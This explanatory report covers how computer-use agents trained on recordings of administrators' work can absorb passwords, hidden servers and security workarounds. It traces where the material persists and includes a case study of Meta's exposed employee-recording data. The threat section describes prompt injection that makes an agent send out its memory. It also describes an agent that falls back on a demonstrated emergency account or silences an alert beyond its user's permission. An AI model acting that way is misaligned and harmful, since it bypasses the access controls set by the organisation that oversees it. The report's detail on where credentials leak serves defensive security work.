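# Security risks of AI agents that learn by observing privileged human operators

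## How do agents learn by watching people, and why does it matter when the person is an administrator?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse, keyboard or command line, as a person would. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language. The agent checks the computer's current state, usually from a screenshot, takes an action such as a click or a typed command, and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. One way to teach an agent a task is to record a person doing it. The recording, called a demonstration, can include screen video, keystrokes, mouse movements and a log of the controls the person used.

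Most demonstrations are fairly harmless, such as filing an expense claim or formatting a spreadsheet. Recordings of privileged operators, whose accounts can change systems or read data that ordinary users cannot, are riskier. Even a recording of a system administrator's routine work can show passwords, unlisted servers and shortcuts around security policy. An agent that learns from the recording may carry any of these into later work for someone else.

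Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, describe the agent as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), which is a rule for choosing action a at step t given the agent's internal state h, its current observation o, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. A demonstration can influence that choice in two ways. Training on it changes π itself, while written instructions and notes leave π unchanged and enter through h, as material the agent uses when it decides. Either way, the agent acts with real permissions, so a mistake that would only produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can, in Chen and colleagues' examples, delete a file or leak a secret.

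### Why developers want recordings of real work

Much of what people do at work isn't written down in any manual. *Work2Skill* (2026), a project that turns demonstrations into reusable instructions, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to submit a reimbursement but doesn't name the company's portal, list the receipts it needs or explain the final checks. Someone who has done this fifty times may struggle to write down every step, but can record themselves doing it in two minutes. OpenAI, in the manual page for its *Record & Replay* feature, recommends recording a workflow when it is "easier to show than to describe in a prompt".

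Developers can also buy demonstrations cheaply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, collected 22,625 of them from students, crowd workers and annotation companies, and reported that the whole dataset cost about $32,000. But their annotators chose tasks from a list of about 200 popular applications and websites. No hired annotator can show how a particular company restarts its payroll system, so capturing that requires running the recorder where the company's own staff do the work.

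*ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) is a desktop agent built to learn from recordings of real work, which are plentiful and true to how people behave. These recordings are hard for developers to use because office workers switch between tasks for hours, so the video doesn't mark where any task begins or ends, and a click position reveals little about what the person was trying to do. Continuous recording also concerns the security team, because a recorder left running captures whatever else appears on the screen.

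An alternative is to have agents learn a new application from its documentation, as in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), which reduces the need for demonstrations. This suits software as the vendor ships it, but a vendor's manual will not describe a customer's internal servers. The approach can also still produce sensitive recordings. The project logged its agents' runs in the messaging application Slack, and its developers are removing account-identifying information from those logs before releasing them.

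Several products already observe what users do on their computers. Record & Replay watches a user perform a workflow once on a Mac and turns it into a skill file, which contains written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads to repeat that kind of task. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a similar feature, Record a skill, which captures the screen, clicks, typing and speech for up to about ten minutes. OpenAI's Computer History logs clicks, typing and app switches so that ChatGPT can refer to a user's recent activity. It is the successor to OpenAI's Chronicle preview, according to *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026). Meta went further and installed a recorder on its US employees' computers to gather training data for work agents, as The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* describes.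 It has since suspended the programme.

### One demonstration, from capture to reuse

Suppose an administrator at a mid-sized company records how she restarts a payroll export that stalls every few weeks. She connects through an undocumented jump host, an intermediate server that leads into a closed part of the network, and types a database password. Before restarting the job, she silences a monitoring alert, because leaving it on would mean filing a change request and waiting a day.

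**Capture.** Wang and colleagues' recorder runs in the background and collects screen video, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree, which is the structured description of on-screen controls and text that an operating system provides to assistive software. On the payroll task, a recorder of this design would capture the jump host's address at least twice, as pixels in the video and as typed characters in the key log, so removing it from one would leave it in the other.

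**Storage and processing.** The files then go to a disk, a company server or the agent's developer. In OpenCUA, nothing left the annotators' machines until they had a chance to review it and uploaded it by hand. A typical task produces thousands of low-level events, too many to learn from directly, so software compresses the recording. OpenCUA's rules discard most mouse movement, merge scrolls, and join consecutive key presses into a single action, write(text). The software then pairs each action with a video frame from just before it. For clicks, it uses a frame from before the mouse began to move, so that the pointer's position does not reveal where the click will land.

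This compression has the side effect of making passwords easier to find. In the raw log, an administrator's password is a dozen separate key events scattered among many others. After processing, it is one clean string labeled as typed text. Administrators also probably produce more such strings than most people. Typed text made up 9.8% of recorded actions on Ubuntu, against 7.9% on Windows and 7.7% on macOS, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Ubuntu users' habit of working in the terminal.

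A developer may train a model on the recordings, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). OpenCUA represents a task as an instruction (I) followed by alternating screen states (s) and actions (a), and trains the model to predict the next recorded action, P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ). If the recorded action is to write a password, the password is part of the correct answer, and training pushes the model towards producing it in that situation. How often a model retains such a string well enough for someone to recover it is an empirical question.

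Wang and colleagues found that models learned little from pairs of states and actions alone, measuring a success rate of 4.4% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They therefore had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a commentary for each step, covering the notable text and images on the screen, the reasoning behind the action and the action itself. With this and other changes, their largest model reached 45.0% on the benchmark's verified edition. The commentary helps the agent generalise, but it could also turn an internal address that was visible only in a screenshot into plain text in the training set.

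The alternative is **distillation**, in which a model reads the recording and writes down what it found, leaving the weights unchanged. The product may be a skill file, as in *Work2Skill*, where the agent that later does the job never opens the original recording. It may also be an entry in agent memory, which consists of notes kept between sessions and placed in the agent's context when they seem relevant. A skill file from the payroll recording might give an agent accurate, working instructions to connect to a named host, log in, silence the alert and restart the export.

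*UI-Mate* (2026) skips the write-up and gives the agent the demonstration itself at run time, matching it step by step to what is on the screen. The recorded steps serve as a hint, and the agent should depart from them where they conflict with the live screen. The weights do not change here either, but the demonstration has to remain available for as long as anyone wants to use it.

**Reuse.** Some months later, a payroll clerk finds that the export has stalled and asks the agent to fix it. The clerk was never allowed onto the jump host and has never heard of it. Most of the security problem comes from this gap between the person who taught the agent and the person who now directs it. Product features can widen the gap. In Claude, for example, a user who saves a skill from a recording can share it like any other skill.

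### Where the observed material stays

By this point, the administrator's password and the jump host's address may be stored in up to three places. These places differ in who can read them and how hard it is to remove a single item.

| Place | Who can read it | Removing one item |
|---|---|---|
| Stored recording | Anyone who can open the files | Cut or delete the file, then find the backups and exports |
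| Skill and memory files | Anyone who can open the text; indirectly, anyone whose request makes the agent load it | Edit a line or delete the file, then find the shared copies |
| Model weights | Nobody by inspection; anyone who can query the model can try to draw the item out | No line to delete; the dependable remedy is to train again without the item |

Data from a recording can remain in one place after it is deleted from another. Anthropic does not keep the video or audio from a recorded skill, but a set of screenshots stays until the user deletes the task that holds them, and the user has to delete the skill itself separately. Similarly, OpenAI's *Chronicle* explains that the Chronicle software, while running, deleted screen captures older than six hours but left the memories written from them on the computer as unencrypted text files, which other programs could read. A short retention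 period for recordings therefore gives less protection than it appears to if the useful information has already been saved in a text file with no expiry date.

Information stored in files can also end up in a model's weights. OpenAI did not train on Chronicle's screenshots, but once an agent used a memory in a later session, OpenAI could use the memory's contents to improve its models if the user's settings allowed it. An administrator who agreed to local notes could therefore end up contributing to training data.

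Weights are the hardest of the three to read and to correct. A company that finds a password in a skill file can remove it in a minute. If it finds that a trained model reproduces the password, it will do better to change the password, because retraining is slow and expensive, and only the model's developer can do it. Wang and colleagues released their models for anyone to download, which is valuable for research, but even they can't correct or recall the downloaded copies.

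### What an administrator adds

The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *privileged access account holder*, defines a privileged user as someone an organisation authorises, and therefore trusts, to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not. The organisation places that trust in a person who has had additional training and has signed an acceptable use policy. An agent that learns from a recording of that person's work learns what the person did, but it has not had the training or signed the policy.

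The most obvious difference between administrators and ordinary users is how much they can access. A clerk's password opens the clerk's part of one application, while an administrator's may open the underlying database and the controls over who else has access. Administrators may also hold emergency or "break-glass" accounts, which Syteca, a security software vendor, defines as accounts reserved for critical situations when standard administrative access is unavailable. Demonstrating these accounts to an agent is dangerous because a recording made during an outage shows the account working quickly but may not show that the outage was the only reason for using it. The screen alone also does not explain why a person skips a step, so Anthropic advises users to talk while they record.

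An administrator's demonstration also creates a record of what they know about the network, including old admin pages, forgotten test servers and firewall exceptions that somebody meant to close. Often only two or three people remember that these exist. That obscurity is a poor defence, but it does keep casual users out, and recording the demonstration weakens it.

This argument about administrators is an inference from how the systems work. OpenCUA's demonstrators were students and paid annotators using personal computers, and those in *Work2Skill* performed benchmark tasks in benchmark environments. Neither project tested what an agent learns from a person running live systems.

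An agent could absorb three kinds of material from the payroll recording, and a defence that works well for one may do nothing for another.

The password is a secret, a value that grants access to whoever holds it. API keys, session tokens and recovery codes are also secrets. Secrets are the most immediately harmful thing in a recording, but also the easiest to deal with. Software can search for many of them because they have a recognisable form, and the organisation can make a leaked secret useless by replacing it. It is better still to arrange for nobody to type secrets while a recorder is running.

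The jump host is an access path, a route to a system or its data. Its address grants no access by itself, but it shows an attacker where to go. A company cannot replace its network layout the way it replaces a password, and filters are likely to miss addresses because they look like ordinary text. In OpenCUA's privacy review, for example, reviewers gave passwords and banking details the highest sensitivity rating, but might rate a lone email address as low or none. An internal hostname would presumably rate no higher. Securing the server itself is a sounder defence than filtering, because a leaked address does little harm if the server requires proper authentication from every visitor.

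Silencing the alert is a workaround, a way of getting work done that departs from the official procedure or security policy. A text search can't detect it, because each click is ordinary and only someone who knows the policy can see that the sequence breaks it. Quality checks may even favour the workaround. OpenCUA's pipeline compares the screen before and after each action and excludes incorrect or redundant steps from training, but a successful workaround is neither. The defence has to come from a person who reviews the procedure or a system that blocks the action no matter who attempts it.

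### Who could turn this into harm

The administrator in the payroll example and the company that deployed the agent are both honest. The threats come from other sources, which require varying levels of skill and access.

An outsider who steals the stored recordings does not need the agent. The raw recordings preserve the order of steps, so they serve as a guide to the company's systems. The attack requires a break-in or a badly configured server, and the amount lost depends mainly on how much the company recorded and how long it kept the recordings.

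A low-privileged colleague starts from a better position because they have legitimate access to the agent. The payroll clerk could ask it which server the export runs on, or for the exact command it used last time. The clerk could also ask the agent to do the job, using access that the clerk lacks. Security engineers call an agent used this way a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who should not have it. Sometimes a colleague can also reach the recorded data without going through the agent. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta halted its recording programme after an engineer discovered that the collected data was accessible across the company.

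Prompt injection lets an attacker influence an agent without having an account. The attacker plants text in a web page, email or document, and the agent reads the text as an instruction. Chen and colleagues call the agent's surroundings "mixed-trust by default", because the user's wishes, harmless content and hostile text all arrive in the same stream of observations. An attacker can use injected text to instruct an agent that has learned from an administrator to send out the contents of its memory. Hostile instructions can also enter that memory if the administrator opens a page containing them during a recording and the agent writes them into its notes. OpenAI warned that Chronicle increased the risk of injection from screen content.

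The remaining case has no attacker. The clerk asks for the payroll export to be fixed, the normal route fails, and the agent falls back on the emergency account because a demonstration showed that it works. Whether the agent succeeds also depends on its access, since the action a model selects is distinct from the permission the system finally exercises, as Chen and colleagues point out. An agent that knows the route will get in if it runs under the administrator's account or has her password in its skill file. If it has only the clerk's account, it will get an error message.

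This case is also the hardest to diagnose afterwards. Chen and colleagues distinguish when a failure becomes visible from when someone introduced the condition that allowed it, and here the two may be months apart. An investigator who looks only at the run will find valid credentials and a procedure that an administrator once demonstrated. The recording the agent learned the procedure from may be in another team's storage or may no longer exist.

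## What does a recording of an administrator's work contain?

A recorder can capture an administrator's screen, the keys she presses, the text that applications expose to assistive software, the contents of a web page, or the characters passing through a terminal. A password hidden in one of these channels often appears in full in another. The recording's contents therefore depend on which channels the recorder uses and how the administrator enters each secret.

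### Screen images and keystrokes

Screen video captures anything the administrator can read on screen. That includes server names in the terminal prompt, internal addresses in the browser, configuration files open in an editor, and the new API key that a cloud console displays once for copying. It mainly misses passwords typed into masked fields, which show dots in place of characters. But many login pages have a button that reveals the password, and if the administrator clicks it to check for a typo, the video captures the password too.

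Software can extract searchable text from screenshots. According to OpenAI, its screenshot-based preview, Chronicle, sent selected frames to the company's servers, along with timing information, local file paths and text extracted from the frames by optical character recognition.

A keystroke log can contain a password that the screen shows only as dots, because the key press passes through the operating system before the application masks it. But the log misses secrets that the administrator never types. If she pastes a password from a password manager, the log records only the paste shortcut, while the video shows the password if she pastes it somewhere that doesn't mask it.

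Operating systems offer some protection against keystroke logging. A Mac can withhold key presses from other programs while the user types a password, but only if the application receiving the password turns this protection on. In the Mac's Terminal program, the protection is a menu option that is off by default.

### Accessibility trees and page source

An accessibility tree contains text as exact characters, so a long token or hostname is recorded without the errors of reading text from an image. *Dear diary*, an analysis of Computer History by the security company Kaspersky, lists what the tree provides on a Mac: window titles, blocks of text, image captions in the browser, the names of the controls a user clicks, and text as the user types it into a field. Computer History doesn't read masked password fields. An attacker would need only the button names to learn what an unlisted admin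 page can do.

The accessibility tree has gaps, partly because some applications support accessibility software poorly. The Linux collector in WorkRecorder, the recorder built for *Work2Skill*, samples the tree every two seconds by default and stops at six levels or 400 elements. It could easily miss a token that appears on screen for one second, but the video would record it.

Page source reveals more than the screen or the accessibility tree because it includes data that the browser never displays. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes describe a Developer mode that gives Codex, the company's coding agent, controlled access to Chrome's debugging interface, so it can inspect network traffic and the browser's live model of the page. OpenAI built this mode for debugging, and it is off by default. A recorder with the same access could copy the session token that a site issues after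 login. It could also read the password in a masked field, since masking changes only how the browser draws the field. An attacker with a working session token can often skip both the password and the second authentication step.

Developers can filter this channel before saving anything from it. OpenAI's now-retired Atlas browser summarised pages into memories and filtered credentials and account-recovery content out of the summaries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*).

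### Why a masked field protects so little

A password field masks a password only within that field. Nothing in the password itself marks it as secret to other software, so the protection ends when the administrator uses it somewhere else. Administrators do this often because much of their work is connecting one system to another.

When an administrator pastes a password into a terminal command, it becomes ordinary text, so the video shows it, the accessibility tree may contain it, and the shell will probably save it.

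A password stored in a configuration file appears on screen whenever anyone opens the file. The person recording may be changing an unrelated setting and not notice the password a few lines above.

A secret in a URL can be exposed in several places, because the browser displays the URL, stores it in its history and sends it to servers that may log it. Database connection strings, which look much like URLs, often put the username, password and server name on one line, so anyone who copies that line has the login details and knows which server they are for.

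Excluding the password manager from a recording is sensible, but a secret copied from it can still be recorded in another application. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* excluded Passwords, 1Password and Keychain Access before trying the feature. Those exclusions would not cover a terminal if he later pasted a password into it.

### What terminal session logs do with hidden passwords

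Many organisations already record administrators' terminal sessions for auditing. These logs are an obvious source of demonstrations because they contain real commands, in order, with their results.

A terminal normally displays each character as the user types it, which is called echo. When a program asks for a password, it turns echo off so that the password doesn't appear on the screen. But the program still receives the characters, and a log of terminal input can record them.

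Sudo, the standard Unix tool for running a command with administrator rights, can log both input and output. This logging is off by default, according to Debian's manual. The Sudo project (2022) published an example with logging turned on. The demonstrator opened a root shell and changed a user's password, typing the new one twice at prompts that did not display it. When he replayed the session, he saw only the prompts and messages. But the separate input file contained the new password twice in plain text, so someone who checked the recording only by watching the replay would miss it.

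Since version 1.9.10, an administrator can tell sudo to hide passwords with the setting `!log_passwords`. According to *sudo changeset 13754:5fa969cfdef4* (Miller, 2022), sudo searches the terminal output for text that looks like a password prompt and, when it finds a match, replaces each typed character with an asterisk until the user presses Enter or the program prints something.

This rule can miss passwords in two ways. The patterns may not match a prompt with unusual wording, although an administrator can add more patterns. And if a program prints a star for each character typed, sudo treats the first star as output and stops masking, so the rest of the password goes into the log. An organisation that collects its logs centrally also has to apply the setting on the log server, because sudo masks passwords where it stores the log.

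Another Linux tool, pam_tty_audit, records what chosen users type at a terminal. By default, it leaves out passwords that don't appear on screen as they are typed. According to its manual page, Linux-PAM's *pam_tty_audit(8)*, the tool recognises password entry when echo is off but the terminal is still collecting input a line at a time. An administrator who wants the passwords logged has to add the `log_passwd` option.

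The manual also describes an exception for SSH, the usual tool for remote terminal access. When someone connects to another machine with SSH, the audit records everything they type, including passwords for software on the remote machine. The remote machine turns off its own echo, but the audit checks only the state of the local terminal. SSH has already set that terminal to pass each key straight through, so the audit's test for password entry never matches. An administrator who works through a jump host is connected this way most of the day.

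Defaults also differ between products. One Identity's commercial product *Safeguard for Sudo 7.1.1* logs passwords by default. A company that plans to reuse its session logs should check the settings that were in force when each log was made, because the logs may contain passwords.

### Why passwords in commands reach the shell history

Turning off echo hides a password only when a program prompts for it. Some administrators include the password in the command itself, for example after `--password=`. The shell displays the password as they type it and normally saves the whole command to a history file for later reuse.

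Attackers search shell history for credentials. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), part of a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, notes that users often type usernames and passwords as command parameters, and that malware called Kinsing has searched Bash history files for them. PowerShell on Windows also keeps a persistent history in a text file under the user's profile, though the older Command Prompt does not.

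Infosec Institute's *MITRE ATT&CK vulnerability spotlight* suggests three ways to keep a password out of the Bash history. The user can type a space before the command (if Bash is configured to ignore such lines), list patterns for Bash to skip, or read the password into a temporary variable through a silent prompt. The first two methods protect only the history file, since the full command still appears on the screen and in any input log. The silent prompt also keeps the password off the screen, but a keystroke log would still capture it.

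Screen contents can outlast the session. A Mac saves the state of open windows so it can restore them later, which can include text that has scrolled past in Terminal. CrowdStrike's *Reconstructing command line activity on macOS* describes how investigators can recover that text even when somebody has disabled or deleted the shell history.

Coding agents produce another set of transcripts. An administrator who asks one to diagnose a server may paste in a configuration file, and the agent may keep the conversation on disk. IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, the documentation for a forensic tool, lists the locations of session logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and several others. Wolfert (2026), who writes about digital forensics, found a tool, ghosttype, that already searches Claude Code's and Cursor's history files for credentials.

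### WorkRecorder: several channels on one timeline

WorkRecorder, a Mac application, deliberately combines these channels. It records a selected region of the screen along with mouse and keyboard activity, and can add accessibility data from the Mac or from a remote Linux desktop. It places everything on a single timeline that follows the video. One entry in a sample recording records a click on a button named "Calendar" at 3.908 seconds, and an index links that click to a matching image.

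Aligning the recording's short text file with its video makes it easier for an agent to work out what the demonstrator did. It would also save time for a thief, who could search the text for the word "password" and go straight to the matching second of the video.

WorkRecorder's full keystroke capture is off by default, so it records that the user typed something but does not log each key. When a user turns full capture on, WorkRecorder stores every key press and release with its character and time.

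Leaving key logging off is the safer default, but developers have a good reason to turn it on because it can substantially improve an agent's performance. *Work2Skill* tested an agent running GPT-5.5 with skill files made from different parts of the same recordings. With all the evidence, the agent fully completed 31 of 64 office tasks. Without the key logs, it completed 14 fewer, a drop of about 22 percentage points. The test covered only one model and one set of tasks. The version without key logs also left out the typed text that WorkRecorder had added to images, so the raw log may not account for the whole drop.

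When WorkRecorder exports a recording, it merges neighbouring typing events into one image and annotates it with the combined text. If full keystroke capture is on, this text could reveal a password that the video showed only as dots.

Remote desktop sessions create the same problem as SSH. When the demonstrator controls a Linux desktop from the Mac, WorkRecorder collects key presses on the Mac, but the password field is on the Linux machine. The Mac receives only an image of that field, so protections that depend on recognising a local password field probably won't apply.

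WorkRecorder also leaves data in more than one place. In its Linux mode, the full sequence of accessibility trees stays in a directory on the Linux side, while the exported recording on the Mac may hold only some snapshots. Deleting the export would leave the full sequence behind. The demonstrator can pause the recording and review it afterwards, but she has to remember to pause before a secret appears.

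### From Chronicle to Computer History

WorkRecorder captures one task at a time. OpenAI's Chronicle and its successor, Computer History, run in the background while people work and record whatever the user is doing. OpenAI announced Chronicle on April 20, 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* (2026). On August 13, OpenAI replaced it with Computer History, which records interaction events instead of screenshots. The details of Chronicle below come from OpenAI's documentation. Those of Computer History come from OpenAI's release notes, Tarre, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, which quotes OpenAI's description.

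| | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| Captures | Screenshots | Clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, app switches and accessibility text |
| Excludes | Microphone and system audio | Screenshots, screen recordings, microphone, system audio and private browsing |
| Keeps raw data on the Mac for | Six hours, if Chronicle was still running to delete it | Up to 48 hours |
| Writes memories using | A temporary Codex session on OpenAI's servers | A temporary Codex session on OpenAI's servers |
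| Leaves behind | Unencrypted text files, until the user deletes them | Unencrypted text files, until the user deletes them |

Computer History is off by default. In a company workspace, an administrator has to allow it before individual employees can opt in, and users can exclude particular apps and websites. OpenAI first withheld it from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, then extended it to Business customers there on August 20. The company processes the events on its servers. It does not train on them, and it keeps them after processing only if the law requires it. As with Chronicle, OpenAI can train on a memory that is later included in a chat if the user's settings allow it.

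The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* calls the move away from screenshots "a deliberate correction". It is probably an improvement for most users, since photographs, video calls and private documents are no longer saved to disk as images. The benefit to an administrator is less clear, because much of her sensitive work is typed text, which Computer History receives directly without having to extract it from an image.

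Recordings also accumulate events quickly. Kaspersky reports a test by digital forensics researchers in which two hours of normal computer use produced about 3,500 events, roughly one every two seconds. The count does not measure how many were sensitive, but at that volume people are unlikely to review the raw stream by hand before the software summarises it.

The raw events are better protected than the summaries. macOS keeps the raw events in a storage area reserved for ChatGPT and any apps the user permits. The summaries are in memory files, which last much longer and are open to any program running under the same user account. Kaspersky points out that this makes the memory files attractive to infostealers, malware that searches a computer for valuable files and sends them to an attacker.

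Kaspersky also writes that the summaries contain no passwords or card numbers. That fits with the feature skipping masked fields, but the article doesn't describe a test with a password typed in a terminal or displayed in a configuration file. Whether such a password reaches a memory file would depend on whether the terminal exposes its text and on what the summarising model keeps.

There is better evidence on access paths. The MacStories reviewer found that Computer History wrote a summary every ten minutes, one of them nearly 700 words long. Under a heading for "important non-obvious context", that summary listed an internal image uploader, the file he had queued for upload, and a colleague he had been messaging. An image uploader poses little risk, but an administrator's internal tools include the ones that control the network, and a summary could list those too.

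### A ten-minute database repair

Suppose a company's online shop stops taking orders because its database server has run out of disk space. An administrator fixes it in ten minutes from a Linux workstation while a recorder collects screen video, every keystroke, accessibility data and page source. The workstation also logs terminal input with pam_tty_audit, and the database server logs sudo sessions.

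| Minute and step | Screen images | Keystrokes | Accessibility tree | Page source or terminal logs | How long it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Signs in to the cloud console with a password and a six-digit code | Dots, then the code | Password and code | Username and code | Password, code and session token | Code: about 30 seconds. Token: often hours. Password: until she changes it |
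| 2: Types the address of an unlisted admin page | Address and page | Address | Address and button names | Address and full page | Until the company closes or moves the page |
| 3: Pastes a database password into a command | Whole command | Command, with a paste shortcut for the password | Whole command, if the terminal exposes it | Whole command in the shell history and audit log | Until someone changes the password |
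| 5: Connects to the server by SSH and types her sudo password at a blank prompt | Server name | Server name and password | Server name | Password in the workstation's audit log | Until she changes the password |
| 6: Opens a configuration file containing a payment service's API key | API key | File name | API key, if the terminal exposes it | API key in the server's output log | Until someone revokes the key, possibly years |
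| 8: Deletes old files and turns off the disk alert for the night | Commands | Commands | Commands, if the terminal exposes them | Commands in the sudo log | While the alert is off; longer if she does this every time |
| 9: Clicks a link to an error report that expires in an hour | Report | Nothing | Link name | Full link, including its access token | One hour |

No single setting removes all the secrets. With keystroke capture off, as it is by default in WorkRecorder, the recorder would not capture the sudo password, but the workstation's audit log would still contain it. The recorder would still capture the API key, because the administrator never typed it. A recorder that took no screenshots would miss one copy of the key but might still collect another through the accessibility tree.

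Computer History would miss the page source and the terminal logs. At the rate in the forensic test, it would record around 290 events during the repair and might condense them into a single memory entry. Even without any passwords, that entry could name the admin page, the database server and the alert she turned off.

The items also stay useful for very different lengths of time. The six-digit code is useless before the repair is over, and the report link expires the same evening. If the company issued database passwords that lasted only an hour, the command from minute three would soon be useless too. The admin page and the API key could stay useful for years.

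The company is probably most likely to overlook the payment API key. If the recording leaked, the administrator would know to change the passwords she had used, but she might not remember that the key was on her screen for twenty seconds while she looked for a different line in the file.

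## How have collections of work recordings been exposed?

In June 2026, Meta staff discovered that anyone in the company could read data from a programme that recorded employees at work to train AI agents. The exposure did not involve an outside attacker, and nobody had to extract anything from a model.

### What Meta recorded

Meta told its US staff about the programme, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), in April 2026. The recorder would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and take occasional screenshots, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). According to an internal memo, Meta's models struggled with tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

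The recorder collected much more than a model would need to learn about dropdown menus. Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters in May that it covered more than 200 apps and websites. Neowin lists Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VSCode among them. Developers use VSCode to open configuration files and run commands, so it can show the same passwords and API keys as an administrator's terminal.

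People could end up in the data even if their own computers had no recorder. Meta acknowledged in a staff Q&A document that MCI would capture emails and chat messages sent to US employees from abroad. If an administrator in Dublin messaged a temporary password to a colleague in California, the password could enter the collection, and the administrator could not switch off the recorder because it would be on the colleague's computer.

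One employee examined MCI's log files with help from Anthropic's Claude and posted the results internally. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave the recorder access to code changes, web addresses and anything employees copied and pasted. She also found that MCI stored this material unencrypted. Paul and Sterling report that other employees replicated the analysis. A Meta spokesperson called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them.

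If she was right about the clipboard, MCI could also capture pasted passwords that a keystroke log misses, even when the password field showed only dots.

Meta's spokesperson gave Paul and Sterling a narrower description of the programme's purpose, saying that MCI focused on how people interact with computers and not on the content of their screens. That may accurately describe what the researchers wanted, but a screenshot taken to show where someone clicked also shows the rest of the window.

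### Promises, objections and a pause button

Meta said it would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance. It said it had safeguards for "sensitive content" but did not explain which types of data these would exclude. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, assured staff that the data would be "tightly controlled" (Landymore, *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up*). Meta also said that only a few engineers could access the raw data (heise online, *After protests*).

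In messages obtained for Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, employees asked how Meta would avoid capturing health and financial information when the recorder could observe Gmail. Bosworth suggested that anyone concerned avoid checking personal email on a work computer. He said the project had completed a privacy review, apparently of "the usual kind", and that employees could not opt out on their work laptops.

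Bosworth's advice about email would not have helped an administrator much, because she needs the company's passwords to do her job, even if she keeps her medical records off her work laptop. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* lists the accidental capture of passwords among the concerns staff raised in Meta's internal forums, alongside immigration status and health information.

The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the tracking by the time Meta offered a button that paused the recorder for 30 minutes at a time. In a memo reported on 2 June, Meta also promised stronger privacy protections and let some staff request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). The petition still grew to more than 1,800 signatures.

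A pause button works best for a planned task, such as filing a tax return, but administrators often handle secrets while focused on repairing something that has just broken. An administrator dealing with a two-hour outage would have had to press the button four times to keep it all out of the recording. The button also did nothing about passwords she might have typed in April and May.

Removing those older passwords would have been difficult. Meta told employees that it would separate the data from their identities, and that it therefore could not look up or delete one person's records. This separation gives some privacy to someone whose personal messages are in the collection, but it doesn't protect a password, which works whether or not a name is attached. If an administrator later realised that she had typed a password while the recorder was running, her only reliable remedy would have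 been to change it.

### How the data became visible

Meta discovered the security problem on Thursday 18 June, according to a timeline from Outlook Business, which cites Meta vice president Stephane Kasriel. Engineers deployed a fix within four hours, but it didn't restrict access to the data. On Monday 22 June, a Meta engineer warned that databases of tracked employee information were still open to everyone at the company. The timeline starts with the discovery, so it doesn't show how long the data had already been open.

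An employee filed a SEV, Meta's term for a high-priority security incident report. Reuters' *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* (2026), based on internal documents, lists the exposed material as full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, data on people and performance, and "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)". TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026), based on screenshots seen by Business Insider, reports that Meta classified the incident as SEV 2, on a scale where SEV 0 is the most severe.

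That list does not include passwords, but the exposed data could still have contained them, most likely in the prompts, since administrators may paste configuration files there. If the sensitivity ratings grade records by how sensitive they are, as the name suggests, anyone browsing the data could have used them to find the most sensitive records quickly.

Meta announced on 22 June that it was pausing MCI. A source told Reuters that the recorder was still running that afternoon, and Meta said the pause would take time to reach everyone. The company also said it had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed" by employees.

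That statement deserves some weight, and TechSpot reported that one employee who was angry about the exposure also saw no evidence of malicious access. But Meta was still investigating when it made the statement, and improper access would be hard to recognise. If the system let every employee open the files, a colleague looking for passwords would leave much the same trace in an access log as a researcher doing her job, so investigators would have to work out why each person had opened the files.

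Bosworth gave a fuller explanation in an interview filmed in late June. He said the original data was "quite secure" and only a handful of people could access it, but a researcher working with it downstream had put it "in a place it wasn't supposed to go". The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports that the data had been transformed by then. Bosworth said Meta did not suspect foul play.

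His account is compatible with Meta's earlier promise about the raw data. Meta could have restricted access to the original recordings to a few engineers and still exposed their contents through a processed copy, which has separate permissions. Researchers can hardly avoid making such copies, and the processing can make passwords easier to find.

### What remains unknown about Meta's data

Kasriel said Meta would restart MCI only when it was confident that its data protection controls worked, and that it had already gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value. In mid-September, Business Standard described the programme as suspended but not permanently cancelled. Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned.

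Meta has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them. This is probably the most important gap in the public account for an administrator whose password was in the collection. Securing or deleting every copy would solve most of the problem if Meta never trained on the data. But a model trained on it might have retained the password, and deleting the files would not remove it from the model.

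Bosworth also told his interviewer that the programme had been gathering too much of the same thing, and that "variance is far more important than a high volume" of repetitive examples. This is a good argument for collecting less, but it also suggests that unusual work is the most valuable to record, and an administrator's emergency repair is more unusual than a routine email reply. A developer following this advice could end up with a smaller collection in which each hour of recording is more sensitive.

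### The screenshots coding agents posted

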